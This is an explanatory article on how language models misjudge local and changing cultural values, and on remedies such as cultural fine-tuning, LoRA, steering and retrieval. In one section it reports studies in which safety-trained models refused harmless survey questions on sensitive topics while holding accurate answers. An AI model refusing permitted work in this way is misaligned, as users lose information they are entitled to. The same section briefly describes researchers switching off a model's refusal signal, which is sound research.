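# Cultural fine-tuning and memory as remedies for language models trained on frozen text

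## What is a frozen training corpus, and what does it leave out?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing, its training corpus. The corpus is called frozen because the developer adds nothing to it after a certain date, the cutoff, although people go on using the model for months or years. Much of the writing also comes from a small number of societies, so a model can give a poor account of how people elsewhere live and what they expect of one another.

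Researchers have proposed two kinds of remedy. The first, cultural fine-tuning, trains an existing model further on material from or about a particular culture. The second leaves the model unchanged and supplies cultural information while people use it, either by looking up relevant text (retrieval) or by keeping a memory that grows with use.

### How a corpus becomes a model

Training starts with pre-training. Software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model estimates how likely each possible next token is, given the ones before it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of ways to keep language models up to date, write the quantity that pre-training tries to reduce as

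L = −(1/T) · Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens and P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.69 to the sum, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, to lower the average penalty. The formula does not measure whether the text is true or polite. A custom described on only three pages has almost no effect on the average penalty compared with one described on thousands.

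A model at this stage can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. In post-training, the developer trains it on examples of instructions with good responses, then adjusts it using people's judgements of which responses are better. The people who write and rank the responses are another source of cultural influence on the model. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) notes that post-training often rests on North American norms and can push a model's output further towards US-centred worldviews. After post-training, the weights normally stay fixed, so conversations with users don't change them.

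OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text. They include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and material that OpenAI's own crawler gathered between about March 2013 and May 2026. The cutoff is approximate. OpenAI's page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, but the summary mentions some data from as late as August. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test for finding where a model's knowledge ends, reports that many models have several cutoffs, which correspond to different phases of training.

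A cutoff also marks only where the corpus ends, and most of the text may be far older. The corpus of OLMo2, an open model, runs to December 2023. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted how often each year followed the word "In" in OLMo2's pre-training data. The most frequent year was 2008 in one training stage and 2010 in the other.

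### The coverage gap and the time gap

A frozen corpus has two separate gaps, though people often treat them as one fault when they call models "Western" and "out of date". The coverage gap concerns whose text is in the corpus, and the time gap concerns what has changed since the corpus closed. A developer could refresh a corpus every week and still have almost nothing in it from rural Java, and even a perfectly balanced corpus would start to go out of date the day after it closed.

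Public holidays are an everyday example of the coverage gap. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rank holidays in the United States accurately but do substantially worse with culturally important events in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. A model would therefore probably give a manager in Ohio better help with a work calendar than it would give a manager in Ghana.

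The make-up of the web explains a good deal of this. In Common Crawl's 2026 data, addresses with African country endings account for 0.61% of pages, Asian endings for 8.89% and European endings for 29.70%. These figures are rough, since about 45% of pages end in .com or .net, which don't indicate a country. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* reports that English made up 42.08% of one 2025 Common Crawl release, and Russian, the next most common language, only 6.48%. The number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of text. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) contrasts Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but very little presence on the platforms that matter for training, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and a disproportionately large presence. Common Crawl acknowledges the excess of English and in December 2024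 invited speakers of other languages to help correct it.

Adding more pages about a society would not necessarily close the gap. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025) points out that for many groups, the available text is more likely to be written about them than by them, which increases the risk of stereotypes. Filtering narrows the corpus further. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) describe a web corpus whose makers discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This filter removes pornography, but also pages that LGBTQ people write for and about themselves.

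Outsiders can rarely check how far this holds for a current commercial model. *Claude Opus 5*, the AI Accountability Lab's assessment of Anthropic's disclosures, found that the company describes its training data mostly in general terms and names only one dataset, Common Crawl.

The time gap affects questions about recent events, such as why Claude Fable 5 became unavailable in June 2026. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Claude's training text predated these events, so Anthropic described them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. According to the notice, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Claude knows of these events "only from this notice".

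When a model is new, the gap can be short. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a cutoff of June 2026 for the model, which came out on 1 September. But the company promises not to retire it before September 2027, when its newest training text will be more than a year old.

In 2021 Bender and colleagues warned of "value-lock", in which technology that relies on a language model reinforces older, less inclusive understandings while social movements are producing new norms and language. They doubted that even large corporations could retrain often enough to keep up. That doubt is now dated, since OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as a new model, not a modification of an earlier one, with data from only weeks before its release. But recent text is only part of a corpus that reaches back many years, and Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, find that models'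 pictures of countries tend to lag several years behind the latest surveys. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) estimates that the share of text likely to be AI-written rises sharply in the most recent years of several large corpora, so some of the recent text may be the output of models with earlier cutoffs.

### Why norms are harder to update than facts

A norm is a group's shared expectation about what is acceptable, which members uphold through approval and sanction. Norms determine, for example, whether a dinner guest should arrive on time or half an hour late. A value is something a person or population holds important, such as religion or independence in children, and researchers usually measure it through survey answers. Culture is the wider term, which Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) define in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* as the pattern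 of thinking, feeling and reacting that distinguishes human groups. Daryani and colleagues stress that people transmit and revise culture over time, which makes it a process rather than a fixed property of a nation. Because culture changes, a developer cannot fill the coverage gap just once.

When a country elects a new president, thousands of articles give the name and the date, and the old answer becomes plainly wrong. Changes in norms are seldom recorded so clearly. People follow most norms without writing them down, and tend to write about one when somebody breaks it or starts an argument about it. Bender and colleagues add that a social movement that is poorly documented and gets little media attention will not reach the corpus at all.

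Norms also differ between groups within a country, and people openly disagree about them. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* gives the example of the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment, which challenged behaviour that many people had long treated as acceptable. Men and women still differ significantly in what they judge to be harassment online, so a developer updating a model has no single correct definition to replace the old one. Any definition will match some people's views and contradict others', which is why the paper calls the choice political.

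Extrapolating from past trends does not solve the problem either. Daryani and colleagues note that after the economic collapse of the early 1990s, several Soviet successor states moved back towards traditional values and a concern with economic and physical security. A model that projected the general modernising trend onto those countries would have been wrong about both the direction and the speed of change.

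### Where new cultural information can go

A developer who wants to correct a model can change its weights, add text to its input, or attach an external memory.

Repeating the whole of pre-training is too expensive for frequent updates, as Chen and colleagues explain, so most proposals train an existing model a little further. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) did this with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They needed fewer than 1,200 training examples and under 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Further training risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities or behaviour as it learns new material.

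Adding text to the input has no training cost, but the operator pays for that text with every request. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so a 2,000-token briefing on local customs adds two cents to each request, or $20,000 over a million requests. The lowest rate in Anthropic's *Models overview* is $0.10 per million tokens, for the small Claude Haiku 5.5, and at that rate the same million briefings would cost $200.

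An external memory is a store outside the model's weights that a system writes to during use and reads from later. A stored passage affects an answer only when the system copies it into the model's input, so the operator pays to process the passage as well as to store it.

| Place | Cost | How long it lasts | How easily someone can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | High for full retraining, low for a small added set, plus the work of gathering data | Until the next training run | Hard if training altered the original weights, easy if the added set is separate |
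| Input | A small charge on every request | As long as the text stays in the input | At once, by deleting the text |
| External memory | Storage, plus the input charge for each passage the system reads | Until someone edits or deletes the entry | Entry by entry, provided someone can find the right ones |

The same information can affect a model differently depending on whether it appears in the pre-training text or the prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with the current year. They asked models what year it was, and also gave them openings such as "In 2025 there" to see whether the next word was in the past tense or in the present or future. Stating a new year in the prompt changed the direct answer in 94.6% of cases across 351 target years, but changed the year implied by verb tense in only 1.7%. The tense pattern came from pre-training. Norms may well behave similarly, with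 a model describing a new custom correctly when asked while its ordinary phrasing still follows the old one, but this is a conjecture because the experiment tested only years.

### Measuring the distance between a model and a population

To test whether a remedy works, researchers need a record of what people think. Most use the World Values Survey (WVS), which has run in seven waves since 1981. The latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to Liu and colleagues. In one question, respondents rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. The average answer is 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States. The survey also lags behind the present. Czolgowski and Iyasele date the fieldwork for this wave to 2017–2022, so a model that had correctly learned a later change in values would score worse.

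Researchers ask a model the same questions, often with a persona prompt, which tells it to answer as a person of a given country, age, sex or education. Czolgowski and Iyasele combined three countries, two sexes, four age groups and three levels of education into 72 personas, and kept the 63 for which the survey had at least ten respondents. They queried the model 100 times per persona and counted the answers. Liu and colleagues instead asked each model to state what percentage of people would choose each option. Both methods produce a distribution of answers that can be compared with the human one.

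The usual measure of the difference is the normalised Wasserstein distance. Picture each distribution as piles of earth on the answer options. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work means the amount of earth multiplied by the number of steps it travels. For n ordered options it has a simple formula:

W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|, summed over k = 1 to n − 1

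F(k) is the share of people who chose option k or a lower one, and G(k) is the same share for the model's answers. Dividing W by n − 1, its maximum, gives a score from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for answers at opposite ends of the scale. Many papers report cultural alignment as 1 minus this score, averaged over all questions.

In this example, people rate the statement "A dinner guest should arrive exactly on time" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement and the figures are invented.

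| Option | People | Model A | People, running total | Model A, running total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The differences add up to 0.75. Divided by 4, this gives a normalised distance of about 0.19, or an alignment of 0.81.

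Suppose Model B's answers are distributed 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.50. Both models put 40% of their answers in the wrong place, so a measure that ignored the order of the options would rate them equally. But Model A's misplaced answers are in the middle of the scale, while Model B's are at "strongly agree". Model B's differences are 0.25, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40, which sum to 1.45 and give a normalised distance of 0.36.

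Real models produce errors of this size. Czolgowski and Iyasele asked Bielik-11B, a Polish model, to answer the question about God as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. The model chose 5 in 90% of its answers, whereas 37% of the real respondents chose 10. The normalised distance was 0.365.

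## How do current models misjudge local and changing values, and why?

Comparing a model with one survey tests how closely it describes a society at a single, recent moment, which Daryani and colleagues call snapshot alignment. Change alignment is their term for how well a model describes the direction, size and timing of a society's changes over the years. Most earlier studies had measured only snapshot alignment. In September 2026, Daryani and colleagues published a test of both on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. All four models placed most countries roughly correctly but described their changes over time poorly.

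### Forty countries on a map of values

The test uses the Inglehart–Welzel map, which social scientists use to compare national values along two axes. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values and draws on questions about God, obedience, national pride and abortion. The second runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize tolerance and political participation. It draws on questions about trust in other people, happiness, signing petitions and homosexuality.

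Daryani and colleagues calculated each country's position from ten World Values Survey questions. They rescaled the answers to each question so that zero was the average of all respondents and one unit was one standard deviation, then averaged the answers on each axis. A country would score 1 on an axis if its average answer to every question there were one standard deviation above the overall average. But most countries lie within 0.7 of zero on each axis, and their average distance from the centre of the map is 0.40 units.

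The sample consists of 40 countries that the survey visited at least three times between about 1999 and 2023. Fourteen of them have four surveys and 26 have three, which gives 134 "country-waves", each one country in one round of the survey. The researchers asked every model to state what share of a population would choose each answer, repeated each question ten times and averaged the results. They worded the prompt in three ways:

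- "a population of adults", with no country or year, as a baseline
- "adults living in Argentina", to see what picture a model gives when nobody mentions a date
- "adults living in Argentina in 2017", repeated for each survey year, to trace a path over time

| Model | Distance from latest survey | Countries for which the latest survey fits best | Average lag behind latest survey | Share of real change covered | Reversals reproduced, out of 6 |
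|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.15 | about 57% | 4.5 years | 56% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18 | 36% | 7.0 years | 45% | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.19 | 42% | 6.0 years | 58% | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.24 | about 57% | 4.7 years | 68% | 0 |

The first column shows that naming a country in the prompt cut the distance between the models' answers and the country's true position from between 0.49 and 0.62 units to between 0.15 and 0.24. But the error varied widely by country, averaging 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst. Most of those five have languages with a great deal of text on the web, so a shortage of text is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

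### Which year do the answers fit?

The researchers dated a model's picture of a country by taking its answers to the prompt without a year and finding the survey closest to them on the map. They left out four countries whose positions had barely changed. Averaged over the other 36, the latest survey fitted every model best, and the fit worsened steadily with older surveys. For many individual countries, however, an older survey fitted better, and the closest survey was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest.

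These lags are rough estimates. A model can't be matched to a survey after the latest one, so random errors in placement can only add to the lag. The errors are also large compared with the movement. A country counted as moving if its path covered at least 0.13 units in a decade, and all four models had average errors larger than that. Picking one survey per country at random would select the latest about 30% of the time, not far below Claude's 36%.

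The test also measures the lag from the latest survey, not the present day. Most of these countries were last surveyed between 2017 and 2020. If a model's answers best match a survey from 2012 and the latest one dates from 2018, the test records a lag of six years, but by 2026 the 2012 survey is fourteen years old. The data cannot show whether the models have picked up any changes since the last survey.

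Being out of date does not explain every error either. Nearly all the countries moved towards the secular and self-expression ends of the map over this period, so an out-of-date model should place them too far towards tradition and survival. Claude, Gemini and GPT did place countries slightly too far towards tradition, by about 0.05 units. But Claude, GPT and Qwen also placed them too far towards self-expression, by 0.04 to 0.12 units. They described people as more tolerant and more politically active than people had described themselves.

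Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference to accuracy, with changes ranging from 0.005 units worse to 0.009 better. Daryani and colleagues had not expected a large shift, because a prompt without a date already points to roughly the present. Still, if the models had an accurate separate record of that year, adding the date should have brought their answers in line with it. The researchers add that the weights may contain such a record, but that a simple instruction may not be enough to retrieve it. This would fit the earlier experiment on verb tenses, in which a year in the prompt changed what models said about the date but hardly affected the rest of their language.

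### How far and when did countries move?

When the researchers asked about a series of years, the models' estimates of countries' values usually shifted in broadly the right direction. For the ten countries whose values had changed in a clear direction, including Germany, Brazil and Turkey, the estimates captured only a median of 45% to 68% of the real change. For the four stable countries, Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus, the estimates shifted more than the survey results did. Four countries are too few for a firm conclusion, but this pattern is what we would expect if the models applied a mild general trend to every country.

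A shuffling test checks for this. A step is the change from one survey to the next, and the test scores how closely the direction of the model's step matches that of the country's real step over the same years. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two steps, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The test then pairs the model's steps with the wrong periods and scores them again.

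Suppose a country first became more secular and later moved towards self-expression. Model A moves it diagonally both times, a little along each axis. It scores 0.71 whether the steps are in the right order or swapped, so it captures the general trend but not the timing. Model B moves the country along the correct axis each time, and scores 1 in the right order and 0 with the steps swapped.

Among the real models, Gemini scored 0.12 higher with the steps in the right order than with them shuffled. Claude scored 0.09 higher, a difference barely distinguishable from chance, and GPT and Qwen showed no reliable difference. The test is weak for countries with three surveys, because shuffling can only swap two steps. In the fourteen countries with four surveys, the differences were larger and GPT also passed. Gemini was the only model to pass every version of the test. Qwen passed none, although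 it came closest to the right amount of movement.

The models did worse still on reversals. Six countries reversed course (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe), so the four models had 24 chances in total to reproduce a reversal. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees in the right survey wave and then moved at least half as far as the country did. Seven attempts met the first condition, and only four met both. Claude's path for Zimbabwe, for example, turned by 150 degrees in the right wave but moved only 19% as far as the country did. A researcher who used these models in place of historical surveys would therefore tend to underestimate change, and would miss most reversals.

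### Survey waves and the language of the prompt

Liu and colleagues had already found signs that models describe recent opinion best. They compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with the last three waves of the survey, using 75 questions shared by all three, and alignment was highest for the latest wave. They suggest this is because the people who rate responses in post-training hold present-day views and the internet contains more recent opinion than old. However, they made this comparison only for countries whose answers the models matched about as well as the worldwide average of human answers did, so it provides little evidence about the countries that models describe worst.

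Alignment differed greatly between countries. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 with the United States and 0.79 with Egypt, where 1 is a perfect match. It was not especially close to China, although a Chinese company built it and it handles Chinese well. Its scores resembled an average across countries more than a distinct picture of each one.

Liu and colleagues also prompted models in the language of each country. Using the local language brought the answers closer to the population's in more than 82% of the 240 combinations of eight models, ten countries and three prompt styles. Averaged over the models, a plain prompt about China scored 0.812 in English and 0.837 in Chinese.

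In the Middle East and North Africa, the effect was the opposite. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 26 models with survey answers from 16 countries in the region. Switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered accuracy by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and even models built for Arabic did worse. When asked in Arabic, models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of the questions, compared with 46.5% in English.

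That last result may be explained by how closely each language is tied to one country in the training text. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, labelled documents from a large multilingual web collection by the place they describe. Among German documents with cultural content and an identifiable place, 63% concerned Germany. For Arabic, the most common country was Egypt, with only 19%. A prompt in German is therefore a much stronger hint about the country than one in Arabic. This cannot explain the whole fall in accuracy, because accuracy fell more in Persian and Turkish than in Arabic, even though the study used each of those two languages for a single country. Zahraei and colleagues point out that models may be less capable in these languages. The two studies also used different methods. Liu and colleagues used the survey's own translations and gave the models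 five worked examples.

### Did post-training hide what the model had learned?

A model may misjudge a society because of the corpus it was trained on, but several experiments suggest that part of the error comes from post-training, the further training a model goes through before anyone uses it.

The most direct way to check is to test the same model before and after. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, did this with Llama 3.1 70B and the Tulu 3 models that other researchers had built from it. The test asked each version to predict 10,000 answers that real people in twelve countries had given to the World Values Survey. Before post-training, the model's answers were somewhat more spread out than people's, with a standard deviation 1.22 times as large. After supervised fine-tuning on example responses, the first stage of post-training, the figure was 0.59. Accuracy rose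 by less than one percentage point, and the distance from the real distributions of answers grew from 0.52 to 0.71. Later stages did not restore the spread. The corpus was the same throughout, so it cannot account for the loss. (Further training on survey answers can narrow the spread again, which is a problem for cultural fine-tuning.)

Zahraei and colleagues looked for knowledge that a model has but does not express. They picked 29 questions on subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. Instruction-tuned models refused these questions 23.9% of the time, compared with 12.4% for harmless ones.

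A refusal still leaves evidence of the answer behind. The model may begin its reply with "I cannot", but at that point it has also given a probability to every other token, including the numbers on the answer scale. The researchers took the probabilities of the valid numbers, rescaled them to add up to 1 and calculated the average answer. They scored it like this:

score = 1 − |model's answer − people's average| / (highest option − lowest option)

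If a model answered 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the human average was 2.6, it would score 1 − 0.6/3, or 0.80. The hidden answers behind refusals scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave openly. Hidden answers were more accurate in 19 of the 23 models that had gone through this kind of training. Zahraei and colleagues call this the alignment veto.

A gap of 0.028 is small, and it disappeared when the researchers widened the set to 222 sensitive questions. Refused and answered questions may also differ in how easy they are to predict. Their evidence from successive stages of training is more persuasive. In OLMo-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, refusals of the sensitive questions rose from 9% to 36% over three stages, while the accuracy of the answers it still gave rose from 0.60 to 0.67. Training had made the model refuse more without making its knowledge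 of these societies worse. The researchers could also switch refusals off by removing the internal signal that produced them, and the model then gave the answers that the refusals had blocked.

Refusal explains only some of the failures. On eleven of the 29 questions, the models often refused but were usually accurate when they answered, which fits suppression. On nine others, mostly about gender equality, they answered readily but wrongly. The remaining nine caused little trouble. GPT-5 had almost no excess refusals and the highest accuracy on the sensitive questions, so excess refusals are not inevitable in a capable model.

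### Which stage of post-training matters?

Zahraei and colleagues trace the refusals mainly to preference training, the later stage that rewards responses people or other models prefer. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about values. They saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at intervals during post-training and asked each copy 550 questions on eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then classified each response as supporting a position, opposing it or staying neutral.

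Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions early and strongly. After one small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of responding neutrally on immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the change in the first tenth of training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions. Both shifts matched the training data, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. The datasets' creators wanted to teach models to follow instructions and had no particular view of immigration in mind.

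Preference training usually moved positions much less, though the largest shift that Bhatia and colleagues list for it, 0.27 on climate change, is not small. They found that the preferred and rejected responses in common datasets tend to take the same position and differ mainly in style. When they built pairs that took opposite positions, direct preference optimisation, a standard method, raised support for immigration by 0.53 in a model that already leaned towards supporting it.

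The two findings are compatible if preference data contains a clear contrast between answering and refusing but little contrast between opinions. Supervised fine-tuning would then set the opinion, and preference training would determine whether the model states it. Nobody has tested this directly. Bhatia and colleagues did not compare models with national populations or examine what pre-training contributed.

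Post-training shifts different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined cases in which a user's personal preference conflicts with a cultural norm. After instruction tuning, Llama models favored the preference more often, while DeepSeek and Mistral models followed the norm more often. The developer's choice of data and method seems to matter more than whether a model is post-trained at all.

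### Knowledge that a prompt does not bring out

A model can also leave out what it has learned even when it doesn't refuse to answer. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, looked for such knowledge inside the model using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activity as a small number of active features. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable idea. One might be active for text about olive oil and another for text about tea.

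The researchers ran 4,334 statements about 22 countries through three models and picked out the features that best indicated which country a statement described. For each country they combined these features into a direction, v. While the model was writing, they added it to the model's internal state, h:

h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength of the push. Without the push or any mention of a country, the models' creative writing came closest to the United States in 33% of cases and to the United Kingdom in 27%. With the push, Gemma-2-9B's writing was more faithful to the culture than writing from a prompt that named the user's country in 48% of comparisons, and less faithful in 24%. Its cultural details were rarer in 53% of comparisons and more common in 17%. The method adds no new text and doesn't retrain the model, so most of those details were presumably in the weights already.

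Other language models judged these comparisons, which is a weakness when the question is whether language models understand a culture. The choice of countries also favours the result. Khanuja and colleagues kept only countries with at least 500 statements in their source, and none of the 22 is in sub-Saharan Africa or South America. They report that the benefit varied between cultures. *The Culture Within* (2026) describes features in a Qwen model that were active when it was about to depart from a norm stated in the prompt. These features predicted the model's response far better than they controlled it, so a developer who finds a cultural feature may be unable to use it to correct the model.

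### The case against the corpus

None of this helps if the model never learned the material. The best evidence that coverage in the training data matters comes from Li, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. They asked OLMo-7B, an older model whose entire training corpus is searchable, to complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures would eat or wear. For each dish or garment the model named, they searched the corpus for documents that linked it closely to that culture. They counted the item as memorised if the link was much stronger than for other cultures.

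The more documents mentioned a culture, the more items OLMo-7B had memorised for it. The rank correlation was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing, where 1 would mean the rankings matched exactly. About 42% of the responses on Mexican food contained memorised items, but none of those on food from Trinidad did. For clothing, 65 of the 110 cultures had no memorised items. The model filled the gaps with things like chicken, rice and jeans, or borrowed from better-documented neighbours, for example by describing Koreans in kimonos. OLMo-7B had not gone through post-training, so post-training cannot have caused this pattern.

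Li and colleagues started from what the model wrote, however, so they would have missed a dish that it had learned but never mentioned. Their results suggest that this happens. Almost all the generic garments appeared at least 1,000 times as often in the corpus as the memorised ones, so the model probably uses common words in place of specific ones it has learned. An unbalanced corpus can therefore leave gaps in a model's knowledge and also keep it from using some of what it has learned. The study covers only food and clothing. It is not known whether opinions about divorce or authority follow the same pattern, and the large errors for Japan and South Korea suggest that the pattern may be more complicated.

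Sahu and colleagues at the AI company Cohere dispute the assumption that cultural knowledge is already in the models and only needs drawing out. They used a language model to label 5.6 million examples from ten datasets, and released the labelled collection as CultureMarkers. Cultural content made up 65% of a multilingual pre-training sample, 12% of a supervised fine-tuning dataset, 18% of a preference-training dataset and 0.8% of a dataset for teaching models to reason. Much of the data used after pre-training is mathematics and code.

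The share clearly drops after pre-training, though not steadily from stage to stage. The 65% probably overstates the share in a typical corpus, because the researchers deliberately sampled many smaller languages, taking 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each other language. Human reviewers also often disagreed about what counts as cultural. A low share in post-training does not prove that a model loses what it learned earlier, and Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much it forgets or overwrites.

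### What each diagnosis implies for the remedy

The two explanations probably apply to different cases. A poor answer about a well-documented country may mean that post-training has narrowed or blocked what the model learned, while the model may have learned little about a culture with few documents in the first place. Which explanation applies affects what a developer should spend money on.

| Likely fault | Typical sign | Remedy it favours |
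|---|---|---|
| The model has the information but refuses to give it | Frequent refusals, accurate answers otherwise | Rewording the question, changing the preference data |
| The model has the information but gives a generic answer | Steering brings out specific details | Better prompts, steering, labels in the training data |
| The model lacks the information | Confident wrong answers, few relevant documents | New text for cultural fine-tuning, or retrieval |

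The simpler remedies also have drawbacks. Zahraei and colleagues found that asking models how an average person in a country would answer reduced refusals on sensitive questions and raised accuracy. This worked 2.6 times as well as telling the model to be such a person. But it also pulled answers towards the average, so they matched the full range of opinion slightly less well. It did not improve answers to the questions on gender equality that models answered readily but wrongly. The researchers expect only training data from the region to help with those.

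Sahu and colleagues tried two remedies in training, both on small models. In the first, they further trained a finished model on the cultural part of a general dataset. Its score on NormAd, a test of social norms in different countries, rose by only 0.2 percentage points, and its mathematics score fell by 5. In the second, they trained a model on the complete dataset, with labels marking the type of cultural content and the place. Compared with training on the same data without labels, this raised the NormAd score by 8 points, left the mathematics score unchanged, and lowered the score on a test of everyday cultural facts by one point. The labels seem to have made existing material easier to use without adding any facts, which gives some support to the view that Sahu and colleagues set out to challenge.

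All these experiments concern the coverage gap. None tested whether a model has learned how a society changed but fails to show it, so the cause of the errors Daryani and colleagues found in how models describe change over time remains unknown. Researchers could investigate this by giving a model a country's earlier survey results in the prompt and asking it again to describe how the country's values changed. If the model still understated the change, missing information could not be the only cause.

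## How is a model fine-tuned for a culture?

Published methods of cultural fine-tuning differ a good deal in their details, but most follow the same five steps:

1. Choose a population, such as adults in Mexico or speakers of Arabic.
2. Gather material that records what those people think, say or prefer.
3. Turn the material into training examples, usually a question paired with an answer.
4. Train the model on the examples.
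5. Test the model on questions that were not among the examples, and compare it with the original.

### From a survey question to a training pair

An early and very cheap method started from the World Values Survey. Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024), in *CultureLLM*, picked 50 survey questions on subjects such as religion, migration and security, and defined nine populations by language. For Arabic they averaged the answers from Jordan and Iraq, and for Spanish those from Mexico and Argentina. One question asks about men and women as political leaders, and it gave them pairs like these:

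| Population | Question | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|
| English (United States) | Do you agree that men generally make better political leaders than women? | Disagree |
| Arabic (Jordan and Iraq) | Do you agree that men generally make better political leaders than women? | Strongly agree |

Training on a pair uses the same penalty as pre-training, but normally applies it only to the tokens of the answer. The Arabic pair omits the views of all the Jordanians and Iraqis who disagreed.

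Li, Sitaram and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on fifty question-answer pairs, but these were too few, and the model improved on some tests and got worse on others. They therefore had GPT-4 reword each question in about ten ways, and kept the original answer so that GPT-4's own opinions would not enter the data. A filter discarded rewordings that strayed too far from the original meaning, but it was loose enough to pass one that changed the goal of making one's parents proud to bringing them "vanity".

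Results were best with 500 reworded questions and declined with 1,000, probably because the extra examples only add new ways of asking for the same fifty opinions. Training one model cost about $6.

### Training a small set of added weights

Researchers who work with open models often use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model stores most of its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million of them. LoRA leaves this matrix, W, as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

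W′ = W + BA

B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 32,768 numbers, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many. The 8 is called the rank, and the developer chooses it.

Using fewer numbers limits the changes LoRA can make to a matrix, which is easiest to see at rank 1. Multiplying the column (1, 2, 0) by the row (3, 0, 1) gives a matrix with the rows (3, 0, 1), (6, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). Six numbers have produced nine, but every row is a multiple of (3, 0, 1). At rank 8, every row of the change is a weighted sum of the same eight rows. Changes of this limited kind are often enough for a modest shift in behaviour.

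If a developer adapts two matrices of this size in each of a model's 32 layers, this adds about 4.2 million weights, which fit in a file of roughly 8 megabytes. The developer can keep one copy of the model and load a different file for each country, or replace a single file when a newer survey comes out.

### Did the model learn a culture or just a format?

Li, Sitaram and colleagues tested their models on 59 existing datasets, mostly for classifying text as offensive, hateful, biased or spam. The models trained for one population scored 8.1% higher on average than the original GPT-3.5 and about as high as GPT-4. A single model trained on all nine populations gained a little over 4%. Korean showed no clear improvement.

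These tests are very different from the survey questions, so the models had not simply memorised the answers. But this also makes the gain harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 often replied that it couldn't judge a post without more context, whereas the trained models usually gave a clear verdict. Some of the improvement may have come from practice in answering directly, which has nothing to do with culture. One way to check is to train the same model on similarly formatted examples with no cultural content.

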